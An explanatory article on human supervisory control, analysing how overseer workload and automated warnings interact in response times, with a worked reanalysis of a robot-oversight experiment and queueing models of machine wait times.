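# How Workload and Automated Support Interact in Human Oversight of Autonomous Systems

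## Overseers, load, support and the meaning of a non-additive effect

Human overseers of autonomous systems watch machines that mostly run themselves, such as drones, ships, driverless cars, robots and AI agents, and step in when something goes wrong. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve articles on the subject and describes oversight as supervising, monitoring and intervening so that an automated system stays safe and serves human goals. The overseer needs enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and enough power to change it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in this sense.

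How quickly an overseer responds depends partly on how much there is to watch and how much automated help the overseer gets. Losing that help may slow responses only slightly in a quiet period but a great deal in a busy one. Statisticians call this an interaction, or a non-additive effect, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. A designer who measures the two effects separately and adds them together can therefore badly mispredict how quickly an overseer will respond when the help fails on a busy shift.

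### What an overseer does

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from an analogy with a manager of human staff, who gives general instructions, leaves the details to subordinates and gets summaries back. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes where necessary and learns from the experience. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other quickly, while lessons feed back into planning only at long intervals. The work is intermittent and mostly mental, unlike flying an aircraft by hand.

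In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) built a simple post of this kind for an experiment. The overseer sits at a laptop showing a map on which three or six simulated robots move back and forth along planned paths, as a mapping drone covers a field. Every five seconds one robot starts to drift off its path at a 15-degree angle. If nobody intervenes within six seconds, it either steers itself back or stops completely. The overseer can correct it by selecting the robot in a list beside the map and then clicking a point on its planned path. In some sessions an orange warning icon appears in the list when a robot drifts, while in the others the overseer has to spot the drift on the map.

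Even here, the overseer must notice that something has changed, work out what it means, and act. This requires situation awareness. Following Endsley (1995), Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) define it in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* as the ability to perceive the elements of an environment, understand their meaning and predict how they will change. At the robot post, that means seeing a track bend away from its line, recognising a fault rather than a planned turn, and foreseeing that the robot may soon stop. Wong and Seet, in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, warn that putting one person in charge of several robots can reduce this awareness and raise workload. Sheridan and Hennessy had pointed out that supervisors of complex systems in general cannot follow every event at once, so much depends on what the equipment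 brings to their attention.

### Load and experienced workload

Load is the demand the job places on the overseer. It comes from the number of machines, the rate and difficulty of events, and the overseer's other duties, which can all vary separately. When Bahodi and colleagues increased the number of robots from three to six, they kept the rate of faults at one every five seconds, so the overseer had more places to look but no more faults to correct. An operations centre that doubles its fleet will usually get more of both. A staffing ratio such as "one overseer to six robots" therefore only partly describes load.

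Experienced workload is the effort that the overseer reports, or that bodily measures suggest, under a given load. The ergonomics standard ISO 10075-1 distinguishes it from the load itself, as Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) explain in their work on control rooms, *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*. The standard uses "mental stress" as a neutral term for all outside influences that affect a person mentally, including task load, and "mental strain" for their immediate effect on that person. Two people under identical stress can show different strain because they may differ in ability, experience and ways of coping. Much of the research literature uses "mental workload" for either or both, and Rey-Becerra and colleagues cite a count of more than 60 definitions. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies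 in Health Care* describes the same split in medical research, between workload as the amount of work to do and workload as a psychological experience.

A designer can set the load, by deciding how many robots one person watches, but can only influence the experienced workload. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, treat workload as depending on task demands and the operator's capacity to meet them. That capacity changes over a shift, so six robots may be comfortable to watch at the start of the night and too many by the end. A questionnaire showing moderate workload does not establish that the load was moderate, because a skilled overseer may have been coping well with a heavy load.

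Very low load also causes problems. Rey-Becerra and colleagues interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy supply company, who described long stretches of passive monitoring, with monotony and reduced attention, broken by network failures that brought several tasks and too much information at once. The dispatchers found the sudden change from calm to high pressure especially exhausting. Six interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that busy and quiet periods differ in more than the number of events, since a peak may arrive when the overseer is least alert.

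### Machine autonomy, support and the four stages of automation

"More automation" at an oversight post can mean more machine autonomy or more support for the overseer. Machine autonomy is what the overseen machines do without human input, such as a robot steering itself back to its path. Support is automated help with watching and directing those machines, such as the orange icon. Sheridan and Hennessy separate the computers that run the task from the computer that helps the human supervisor, and note that one supervisor with one such computer may direct many task computers. Greater autonomy mostly changes the load, because fewer events need a person, while better support changes how quickly and how well the person handles the events that remain.

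Support itself comes in several kinds. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages, each of which automation can take over to a greater or lesser extent. Applied to the robot post, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What support could do | What remains for the overseer |
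|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect every robot's position on one map | Spot the drift, judge it, choose a correction and carry it out |
| Analysing information | Compare each position with the planned path and show a warning | Check the warning, choose a correction and carry it out |
| Deciding | Propose a point at which the robot should rejoin its path | Accept or reject the proposal and send the command |
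| Acting | Send the robot back unless the overseer objects | Watch, and veto mistakes |

The post that Bahodi and colleagues built had the map and, in some sessions, the warning. The last two rows are extensions of it.

The degree of automation rises when automation does more of the work within a stage and when it extends to later stages. This gives a ranking without a unit of measurement. A system that does all of the analysis and none of the deciding cannot be clearly ranked against one that does a little of both.

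Griffiths and colleagues compared two degrees of automation in a simulated air traffic control task with 204 students. The lower-degree system highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and participants had to judge which pairs would come too close and intervene. The higher-degree system resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both systems missed the same six of 30 conflicts, and participants with the lower-degree system resolved the missed conflicts faster. This fits an earlier meta-analysis that Griffiths and colleagues cite, in which a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when the automation failed.

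"Losing support" is ambiguous for the same reason. In the sessions without warnings, Bahodi and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would have only the map. The students in the air traffic task had help that usually worked and then failed without notice. An overseer with such help may have stopped checking, a form of over-reliance that researchers also call complacency or automation bias. A measured harm from losing support therefore applies to the kind of loss the experimenter arranged, and it may understate the harm from an unannounced failure.

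The framework has critics. Irons and colleagues note that levels of automation are contentious, partly because they leave out how people and machines work together. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a paper by Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. The stages are still useful for describing what a piece of support does, but its performance at a particular post under high load should be measured there.

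### When two losses do not add up

Suppose an overseer takes 10 seconds to respond to a fault when load is low and support is high. High load alone adds 2 seconds, and losing support alone adds 3 seconds. If the two effects were additive, an overseer who faced both would take 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 seconds, but in a trial the overseer takes 20 seconds.

| | High support | Low support | Cost of losing support |
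|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 10 s | 13 s | 3 s |
| High load | 12 s | 20 s (15 s if additive) | 8 s (3 s if additive) |

The interaction contrast is the cost of losing support under high load minus its cost under low load:

(20 − 12) − (13 − 10) = 8 − 3 = 5 seconds.

Calculating the effect of load instead gives the same result. High load adds 7 seconds without support and 2 seconds with it, a difference of 5 seconds. The extra 5-second saving appears only when high load and support are both present, so it cannot be attributed to either one alone.

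Other fields use the same sum. Epidemiologists apply it to the risk of disease under two risk factors. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives the formula and calls it the interaction contrast, which is zero when the two effects add. Psychologists apply it to average response times. In *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups*, a positive value means the effect is super-additive and a negative value means it is sub-additive.

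The effects of load and support can be expected to add in some cases and not in others. *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) explains that additive effects are consistent with two successive processes, and the usual reading is that each factor then affects only one of them. If warnings shorten the time to notice a fault, and high load only lengthens the time to correct it, the two effects should roughly add. At the robot post, both factors affect the time to notice a fault. If an icon catches the eye in one second however many robots there are, and an overseer without icons checks the robots one by one at a second each, the search without icons takes 2 seconds on average with three robots and 3.5 seconds with six. Losing the icon therefore adds 1 second in the small fleet and 2.5 seconds in the large one, an interaction contrast of 1.5 seconds even if the overseer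 is never tired or flustered.

Whether effects add also depends on the scale used to measure them, as *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* shows for medical treatments. In the example, high load makes the response 20% slower and losing support makes it 30% slower. Multiplying these effects gives a response time of 15.6 seconds, while adding them gives 15. For an oversight post, seconds are usually the right scale, because a drifting robot stops after a certain number of seconds, regardless of the normal response time.

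A positive contrast means that the losses compound under load, so support helps most when the overseer is busiest. The response times that Bahodi and colleagues measured tend toward this pattern. *A comparison of audible, visual and multi-modal communication* (2024) provides a parallel from a simulation in which 50 people answered requests from robots. The way the robots communicated mattered more for the overseers' awareness when each person had more robots to watch. The parallel is indirect because the study compared forms of communication and did not remove support altogether.

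When the contrast is zero, the losses are additive. Support saves the same 3 seconds in a quiet period as in a busy one, so a designer can estimate its value in either.

A negative contrast means that support helps less under high load, or does harm. If the overseer in the example took 13.5 seconds with high load and low support, losing support would add 1.5 seconds, compared with 3 under low load, so support would still help. If the overseer took 11 seconds, losing support would shorten the response by a second, from 12 seconds. The contrast is negative in both cases (−1.5 and −4 seconds), so a designer also needs to look separately at how losing support changes response time under high load. Support can do harm if it takes time that a busy overseer does not have. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators who do not trust a system may spend much more time checking it. Irons and colleagues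 cite some evidence that people prefer less automation when workload is high and the task is complex, which also suggests a negative contrast, though preferences are weaker evidence than response times.

Averaging over quiet and busy periods hides the difference between these patterns. In the example, if half of all faults occur in each kind of period, losing support adds 5.5 seconds on average. The average would be the same at a post where losing support always adds 5.5 seconds, or at one where it adds 12 seconds in quiet periods and subtracts 1 second in busy ones. The problem is worse when faults are split unevenly between quiet and busy periods, as they often are in real shifts. If nine in ten faults occur in quiet periods, the average increase in the example is 3.5 seconds, close to the 3 seconds of a quiet period and far below the 8 seconds of a busy one. Suppose a machine can safely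 wait 16 seconds for an answer. The additive forecast of 15 seconds and the plain average of the four measured times, 13.75 seconds, are both within that limit, but the busy overseer without support takes 20 seconds.

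## A worked experiment with three or six robots, with and without warnings

The times in that example are invented, but Bahodi and colleagues measured real times for the same four combinations of load and support. They recruited 22 people aged 19 to 28, mostly university students, to oversee the simulated robots described earlier. Ten had some experience with autonomous robots, mainly vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. The analysis covers 21 participants because one preferred to watch and never corrected a robot.

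Every participant worked through all four combinations of three or six robots, with or without warnings. This within-subjects design compares each person with themselves, so differences in skill between people matter less. The order of the sessions varied between participants to keep practice from favouring one combination. Each session lasted 2.5 minutes, with a new deviation every five seconds, or about 30 per session. A robot earned ten points for each second on its path, five for each second off it and none while stopped, which gave participants a reason to correct it quickly.

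Bahodi and colleagues chose three and six robots based on the fan-out model, a formula for how many robots one person can manage. They concluded from it that three is a reasonable number and that more would be very challenging. They held the total fault rate constant across the two fleet sizes to keep faults from piling up in a queue, so each robot drifted about ten times per session in the small fleet and about five times in the large one.

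In all four sessions, a red triangle in the list marked any robot that had stopped completely. The sessions without warnings lacked only the orange icon for a drifting robot, so "without warnings" here means without early warning.

### What removing the warnings cost

The main measure is the average time from the start of a deviation until the participant corrected it. Bahodi and colleagues report the differences between sessions, which are enough to rebuild the two-by-two table relative to the easiest session, three robots with warnings.

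| | With warnings | Without warnings | Cost of removing warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots | baseline | +1.047 s | 1.047 s |
| Six robots | +0.177 s | +2.289 s | 2.112 s |
| Cost of three more robots | 0.177 s | 1.242 s | |

If the effects were additive, the hardest session would have been 0.177 + 1.047 = 1.224 seconds slower than the easiest, but it was 2.289 seconds slower. The interaction contrast is therefore 2.289 − 1.224 = 1.065 seconds, which is also the difference between the two values in the last column. Nearly half of the slowdown in the hardest session occurs only when the larger fleet and the missing warnings are combined.

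For response time, Bahodi and colleagues compared the sessions in pairs and did not calculate or test this contrast. Removing the warnings slowed participants significantly with either number of robots, while adding three robots slowed them significantly only when there were no warnings. This pattern does not establish an interaction, because adding robots could have the same true effect with and without warnings and still reach significance in only one case.

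Bahodi and colleagues do not state whether the standard errors printed with the differences describe differences within the same participants. If they do, the contrast has a standard error of about 0.6 seconds and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 2.3 seconds. The best estimate is that the two losses compound, but the data from 21 people do not rule out that they simply add.

### Why the warnings mattered more with six robots

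The extra robots mainly gave participants more places to search. Psychologists study this kind of task by asking people to find a target among other items on a screen. The usual measure is the slope, which is how much the response time rises with each added item (Wolfe, 2016, *Visual Search Revived*). Without warnings, three more robots added 1.242 seconds to the response time, a slope of about 0.41 seconds per robot. With warnings, the slope was about 0.06 seconds per robot, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

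Laboratory searches show the same change in slope. In *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, Kieras and Meyer (2026) model data from an experiment in which people looked for a red bar among green ones, or for a 2 among 5s, drawn as on a digital clock. Extra items added almost no time to the search for the red bar, but each one added at least 50 milliseconds to the search for the 2. People can often see colour from the corner of the eye, but they often have to look directly at a fine shape to make it out. Spotting an orange icon in a short list is probably like finding the red bar, while spotting a slight bend in a robot's track is probably more like finding the 2.

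Other researchers have tested this interaction directly. In *Exposure to arousal-inducing sounds facilitates visual search*, each extra item added 62 milliseconds to the search time when the target was inconspicuous and 2.7 milliseconds when it stood out. In *Impact of active and latent concerns about COVID-19 on attention*, each extra item added 82 and 6.5 milliseconds, respectively. The interaction between set size and type of search was highly significant in both. These experiments used still displays, not robots, but they make it more believable that the contrast at the robot post is real.

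If the overseer checks the robots one by one, as in the earlier example, each added robot lengthens the search on average by half the time of one check. Michaelsen, Janczyk and Liesefeld (2026), in *Estimating stimulus-processing time via position slopes in visual search*, write this as

response time = a + b × s/2,

where *s* is the number of items, *b* the time to check one, and *a* everything that does not depend on the search, such as moving the mouse. A slope of 0.41 seconds then implies about 0.83 seconds per check. A full round takes about 2.5 seconds with three robots and 5 seconds with six. If warnings make the round unnecessary, the cost of losing them should roughly double when the fleet doubles, and it did, from 1.047 to 2.112 seconds.

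The 0.83-second estimate is rough. Michaelsen and colleagues call the assumptions behind the formula "certainly wrong", because people skip unlikely items, sometimes give up early and recheck items. Adding items also crowds the display or spreads it out, which changes how easy each one is to see. Kieras and Meyer add that people can take in several objects in one glance. Wolfe, who defends the use of slopes, agrees that a slope alone cannot show whether people searched one item at a time.

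Still, 0.83 seconds per robot is much slower than the laboratory figures, and the layout of the post may explain why. A robot that has only just left its path looks normal, so an overseer who checks it then has to check it again later. After spotting the drift on the map, the overseer must also find the robot in the list to select it, and this second search also takes longer with more robots. The orange icon shortens both searches because it appears in the list, on the entry the overseer needs to select.

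Air traffic displays provide a closer comparison. Palmer, Clausner and Kellman (2008), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Displays via Perceptual Cues*, asked 40 undergraduates to look for two aircraft on a collision course among 2, 7 or 12. Each added aircraft lengthened the search by 0.53 seconds when there was such a pair and by 1.13 seconds when there wasn't. Like the robot operators, participants had to judge a relation, in this case between the paths and altitudes of two aircraft, which takes longer than recognising a colour.

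Palmer and colleagues also tested a different kind of support, drawing higher aircraft larger, darker or both for some participants so that they could see altitude at a glance. With both cues together, accuracy improved about as much as if five aircraft had been removed from the screen. The cues did not significantly change the slope, although with only ten people per version of the display, a modest change could have gone undetected. Participants still had to search because the cues showed the altitude of every aircraft without singling any out. In a second experiment, participants with the cues answered more than two seconds faster, but every display had 12 aircraft, so the slope could not be measured. A designer who wants response times to stay flat as a fleet grows should therefore ask whether the support identifies the machine that needs attention or only makes each machine easier to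 read.

The red triangle marked stopped robots in every session, so if the search explanation is right, the time to rescue a stopped robot should have depended little on the orange icons. Bahodi and colleagues found no significant difference in that time between any two sessions. This is a weak check on the explanation, because stops were rare.

### Stops, self-corrections and points

Both stops and self-corrections became more common in the hardest session, and the same subtraction gives a contrast for each.

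| Cost of removing warnings, per session | Three robots | Six robots | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots stopping | 0.48 more | 1.52 more | 1.05 |
| Share of deviations that ended in self-correction | 1.6 points more | 13.0 points more | 11.4 points |
| Total time robots spent off their paths | 8.7 s more | 19.7 s more | 11.0 s |
| Score | 61 points less | 172 points less | 111 points |

The pattern is clearest in self-corrections. Their median share was about 18% in the hardest session, with six robots and no warnings, and zero in the other three. The hardest session differed significantly from all the others on this measure. The evidence from stops is weaker. Without warnings, participants had about one more stop with six robots than with three, but the difference was not significant.

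The six-second limit on corrections helps explain why failures appeared so abruptly. If selecting a robot and clicking on its path takes two seconds, the overseer has four seconds to notice the drift. Checking three robots in turn takes 2.5 seconds, so the overseer always notices in time. Checking six takes 5 seconds, so the overseer notices about a fifth of the deviations too late. The two seconds are an assumption, but the example shows how a steady rise in search time can produce no failures at three robots and many at six.

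Participants allowed some of the self-corrections on purpose. Two told the interviewers that they had been more willing to let robots correct themselves when there were many of them, while others said that they had been too slow. Bahodi and colleagues found no significant difference between sessions in manual corrections and concluded that participants had intervened consistently. But more self-corrections should reduce the share corrected by hand, so the lack of a significant difference may only reflect the small sample.

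Self-corrections and stops also distort the response times. The average includes only deviations that a participant corrected, so it leaves out a response that would have taken eight seconds. Suppose 82% of responses in the hardest session averaged 4 seconds and the other 18% would have averaged 8. The recorded average would be 4 seconds, but the average over all deviations would be 4.7. The other sessions lost far fewer slow responses, so the true contrast is probably larger than 1.065 seconds, except to the extent that participants were waiting on purpose.

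The score barely reflected any of this, because most robots were on their paths most of the time, whatever the overseer did. A session with no deviations would earn 4,500 points with three robots and 9,000 with six. Removing the warnings lowered the score by about 1.3% of the maximum with three robots and 1.9% with six. An operator who judges an oversight post by the fleet's total output could easily miss a doubling in the effect of losing warnings.

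### What the participants reported

After each session, participants rated the task on a questionnaire from Klepsch and colleagues' *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*. The two statements closest to experienced mental effort were that the task required keeping many things in mind at once and that it was very complex. Agreement with both rose when there were more robots and when there were no warnings. Bahodi and colleagues report no significant interaction for either statement.

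For the first statement, that conclusion matches the printed test, *F*(1, 60) = 0.957, *p* = 0.332. For the second, the printed values are *F*(1, 60) = 0.023 and *p* < 0.001, which are inconsistent because an *F* that small corresponds to a *p* of about 0.88. The *p*-value is probably the misprint, since the text treats the result as non-significant. The ratings do not contradict the response times, because effects on a seven-point scale can be additive even when effects in seconds are not, and 21 people may be too few to reveal a modest interaction.

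A third statement, that it was exhausting to find the important information, fits the search explanation less well. Participants agreed with it less when they had warnings, as expected, but Bahodi and colleagues report no significant effect of the number of robots. In the interviews, two-thirds said that no session had been unmanageable, and one participant said that the number of robots hardly mattered compared with having warnings. A manager who relied on such reports might conclude that six robots without warnings was an acceptable load, although deviations regularly went uncorrected.

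In interviews, more than half of the participants said that when warning icons were available, they used the map mainly to send robots back to their paths. One had started by watching the robots, then found it "much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Six preferred the map even with warnings. Bahodi and colleagues worry that watching the list weakens situation awareness, because the overseer reacts to one alert after another without following the fleet as a whole. They did not measure awareness separately, so this concern is based on what the participants said.

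If the icons failed without any alert, an overseer who had stopped looking at the map might not notice until a robot stopped, so the 2.1-second delay with six robots is a poor estimate of the effect of such a failure. Five participants suggested also showing the warnings on the map, which would also reduce looking back and forth.

Participants also rated the robots as more autonomous in the sessions with six, even though the software was identical. One participant noticed a likely reason, which was that each robot went wrong more often when there were fewer of them. An overseer of a large fleet may therefore trust each robot more just because the faults are spread across more robots.

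### How far the result carries

The participants were novices, and experience may change both how fast people notice a fault and how soon they choose to act on it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised one simulated robot exploring tunnels. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. At the robot post, experienced overseers might leave a drifting robot alone for a few seconds because it often corrects itself. Their response times would then be longer than novices', even if they were just as attentive. Practice might also make each check faster, which would shrink the contrast.

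The sessions lasted 2.5 minutes, which is too short for fatigue or boredom to build up. Even the "low load" sessions had 12 faults a minute, so they are weak evidence about an overseer who waits an hour for the first alarm. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), 20 participants supervised a real four-legged robot in ten-minute sessions with no alerts, alerts at a fixed threshold, or alerts from a policy that had learned when to ask for help. Each participant supervised only one robot, so the experiment cannot show whether alerts become more valuable as load rises.

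The constant fault rate also limits the result. Because faults did not increase with the number of robots, the contrast between three and six robots mostly reflects the extra searching. Adding real machines usually adds faults too, so an operator would have to allow for the time some faults wait while the overseer deals with others.

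## Estimating how long machines wait for a human response

Before building a system, a designer can estimate how long machines will wait for a human response from how often they will need a person and how long each request will take to handle. Even a rough estimate shows whether workload and automated support are likely to interact. Splitting the wait into parts first helps, because workload and support affect different parts.

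### Three parts of a machine's wait

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, proposed splitting a machine's wait into three parts for people who supervise several drones. The wait starts when the machine's performance drops below an acceptable level, either suddenly, as when an engine fails, or gradually, as when a badly calibrated gyroscope carries it off course. Unnoticed time lasts until the overseer notices the problem, queue time lasts until the overseer has finished with other machines, and handling time lasts until the overseer has worked out a solution and sent the command.

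Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two rovers that need help at almost the same moment. The overseer turns to one immediately, so that rover waits only while the overseer solves its problem. The second rover waits until the overseer has solved both problems, and it may wait seconds or minutes longer if the overseer misses its message.

An alert cuts the unnoticed time, and a recommended solution cuts the handling time. The warnings in the robot experiment cut unnoticed time, because they spared the overseer a search that grew with the fleet. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured unnoticed time, queue time and handling time in a simulation with four drones, and unnoticed time was the largest. But queue time is the easiest to calculate, and it produces a strong interaction between load and support even if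 the overseer notices everything.

### How a queue makes the losses compound

Cummings and Mitchell describe people as serial processors of complex problems. An overseer can switch quickly between problems but solves only one at a time, so the others wait in what queueing theorists call a single-server queue. In the simplest version, requests arrive at random and independently of each other, at an average rate λ. A busy overseer handles them in order of arrival, at an average rate μ. Handling times also vary at random, with many short and a few long.

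A new request finds *L* others ahead of it on average, including the one in progress. Each takes 1/μ on average, and so does the new request itself. Its mean time from arrival to completion, *W*, is therefore

*W* = (*L* + 1)/μ.

The average number of requests present equals the arrival rate times the average time each one stays, so *L* = λ*W*. Putting this into the first equation and solving for *W* gives

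*W* = 1/(μ − λ), or mean time = 1/(service rate − arrival rate).

The difference μ − λ is the overseer's spare capacity. For example, an overseer who handles a request in 15 seconds with support and 24 seconds without it can handle 4 requests a minute with support and 2.5 without. In this example, the machines make one request a minute in quiet periods and two in busy ones.

| | With support | Without support | Cost of losing support |
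|---|---|---|---|
| One request a minute | 20 s | 40 s | 20 s |
| Two requests a minute | 30 s | 120 s | 90 s |

High load alone adds 10 seconds to the 20-second baseline wait, and losing support alone adds 20, so if the effects were additive, the wait under high load without support would be 50 seconds. The model gives 120 seconds, an interaction contrast of 70 seconds. Multiplying the effects also gives too low an estimate, because losing support doubles the wait under low load but quadruples it under high load.

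The 70-second difference comes entirely from time in the queue, because losing support adds 9 seconds of handling time at either load. Without support, requests queue for 16 seconds in quiet periods and 96 seconds in busy ones, compared with 5 and 15 seconds with support. Losing support always reduces capacity by 1.5 requests a minute, which cuts spare capacity from 3 requests a minute to 1.5 in quiet periods and from 2 to 0.5 in busy ones. The model doesn't include fatigue, panic or forgetting, so they don't contribute to the difference.

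At three requests a minute, the supported overseer would still respond in an average of 60 seconds. The unsupported overseer would fall behind by half a request every minute while the peak lasted, so the wait would keep growing and never settle at an average.

Averages also hide the long waits, which are often the dangerous ones. In this model, with support, 5% of requests take more than a minute in quiet periods and 14% in busy periods. Without support, the shares rise to 22% and 61%. How much a long wait matters depends on how much spare time the mission has. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a drone with spare time in its route can wait with little effect until that time runs out, after which any further delay makes it miss its target.

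The 120-second wait is a long-run average. If the queue starts empty, waits take about half an hour to reach that level at these rates, so a ten-minute burst would do less harm than the table suggests.

### Uneven requests and small fleets

Air traffic engineers met the same curve at airports. *Delays in Landing of Air Traffic* (online since 2016) recalls an earlier result that the average delay of landing aircraft increases rapidly as arrivals approach the airport's handling capacity. How rapidly depends on how uneven the traffic is. Kingman's approximation, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the queue time for other patterns of arrival and handling:

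queue time ≈ *u*/(1 − *u*) × (*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²)/2 × mean handling time.

Here *u* is utilisation, the share of the overseer's time spent handling requests. It equals λ/μ, which is 25% and 50% in the supported cells of the table and 40% and 80% in the unsupported ones. *c*ₐ measures how much the gaps between requests vary, and *c*ₛ measures how much the handling times vary, each as a standard deviation divided by its mean. Both are 1 in the simple model, so the middle factor is also 1 and the formula gives the same 96 seconds of queue time as before.

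If every request took the average time to handle, *c*ₛ would be zero, all four queue times would halve, and the contrast would fall to 35 seconds. If requests came in bursts, with *c*ₐ at 2, the contrast would rise to 175 seconds. If requests arrived at even intervals and each took the same time, no queue would form. The machines would then wait 15 seconds with support and 24 without, at either load, and the contrast would be zero. Two posts with the same average load can therefore differ widely, with a large interaction at one and none at the other. Bahodi and colleagues spaced their faults exactly five seconds apart, which removed one of the main causes of queues at real posts.

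Handling times also vary in mixed fleets, since a drone that needs a new route takes longer to help than one that needs a photograph checked. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, simulated such fleets and found that heterogeneity in handling times above 40% lengthened average waits.

The simple model also assumes that requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many are already waiting. That is reasonable for calls from passengers or new hazards on a map, but a robot that has stopped and is waiting for help usually makes no further requests. With three such robots, at most two can be waiting while the overseer helps the third.

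Suppose each machine runs for three minutes on average between requests. Three machines would then make about one request a minute and six would make about two, as before, but only while they are running. The standard formula for a queue with a limited number of sources gives these mean times:

| | With support | Without support | Cost of losing support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three machines | 17 s | 30 s | 13 s |
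| Six machines | 23 s | 46 s | 23 s |

The contrast shrinks from 70 seconds to 10. Part of the harm now appears as lost running time, because stopped machines make no requests but also do no work. Six machines run 89% of the time with support and 80% without it. The ceiling also matters less in large fleets of reliable machines. Sixty machines that each need help every half hour also make about two requests a minute, but without support they would wait 87 seconds on average. A designer who tests a post with six unreliable machines and then deploys it with sixty reliable ones may see a much larger interaction than in the test, even though the nominal load is the same.

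### The 70% limit

Engineers often say that an overseer should be busy no more than 70% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the figure to cognitive and physical limits, and Cummings and Mitchell write that performance is significantly worse beyond it. The queueing formula has no such threshold. It can be rewritten as

mean time = handling time/(1 − utilisation),

which is twice the handling time at 50% utilisation, 3.3 times at 70%, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. The curve gets steadily steeper, and nothing special happens at 70%.

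Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, trace the figure to 1978 work on air traffic control by Schmidt, who used simulations to measure handling times, fed them into a queueing model, and found that the average delay rose rapidly between 65% and 75% utilisation. A queue would produce roughly the same rise even if the overseer never tired, so this is weak evidence of a human limit. Lee and colleagues also cite Cummings and Guerlain (2007), who found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation, and a 2010 experiment with drones that found the same effect. They regard the finding as robust.

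Lee and colleagues' own experiment did not reproduce it. In the experiment, 28 students set the speeds of incoming aircraft so that none would collide. Breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds alternated with spells of work lasting from 75 seconds to four minutes, and the researchers calculated utilisation from the start of the latest break. The chance of an error rose linearly, from about 28% when utilisation was one third to about 36% when it was 90%. But every participant was busy 90% of the time overall, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done on a shift at 60%. It also measured errors rather than delays, and a queue may affect delays most.

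Nehme's data come closer to supporting the rule. Participants supervised simulated vehicles of several types for ten minutes, and Nehme measured how quickly they reacted when a new threat area appeared across a vehicle's path. When utilisation was between 80% and 90%, reactions were slower than at moderate utilisation, and scores were lower than when utilisation was between 60% and 80%. In the fleet of identical vehicles, reactions were already slower between 70% and 80% than between 60% and 70%.

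Differences between people may explain part of this pattern, because Nehme observed utilisation and did not assign it. Someone who works slowly spends longer on each request, so they are busy for more of the session, and they probably also react late to threats. Slow reactions would then correlate with high utilisation even if being busy did not slow anyone down.

So 70% is a sensible warning level, but a designer can set a better one based on how long the machines can wait. If the average time must stay below *T*, the formula requires utilisation below 1 − (handling time/*T*). For a limit of 60 seconds, an overseer who needs 15 seconds per request can be busy 75% of the time, and one who needs 24 seconds only 60%. Losing support at two requests a minute raises actual utilisation from 50% to 80% and also lowers the acceptable level from 75% to 60%, which a fixed 70% limit would not reflect.

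### Why problems go unnoticed

The queueing formula covers only the wait after the overseer notices a request, and the time before that is harder to predict. Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness can fall under high workload, because events compete for attention, and under low workload, because people get bored or complacent. Requests could therefore go unnoticed longest when workload is very high or very low. Nehme's results were clear only at high utilisation. At low utilisation, reactions were slower than at moderate utilisation in one fleet and faster in another.

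Psychologists disagree about why attention runs short, and their explanations imply different interactions between load and support.

Resource theories treat attention as one or more limited supplies that tasks share. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, report that multitasking raises workload most when the tasks look alike or use similar mental resources. On this account, losing support should have little effect on an overseer with attention to spare but a larger effect on one already at the limit, so the contrast should be positive. Support should also keep more of its value under load if it draws on a different resource than the task does. For example, an overseer whose eyes are fully occupied should gain more from a spoken alert than from another icon.

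Bottleneck theories hold that people can see and hear several things at once but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose an overseer needs three seconds to decide what to do about one drone, and an alert about a second drone appears one second into that decision. Reading the alert takes one second if it is an icon and two if it is text. Either way, the overseer has read it by the time the first decision ends, so the icon saves nothing. In a quiet period it would have saved a second, so the contrast is −1 second. Now suppose the alert is an icon and support shortens each decision from three seconds to two. The overseer responds to the second drone two seconds sooner, because both decisions are a second shorter. In a quiet period the saving would have been one second, so the contrast is +1 second. Bottleneck theories therefore predict that load reduces the value of faster reading and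 increases the value of faster deciding, at least when the overseer can read and decide at the same time.

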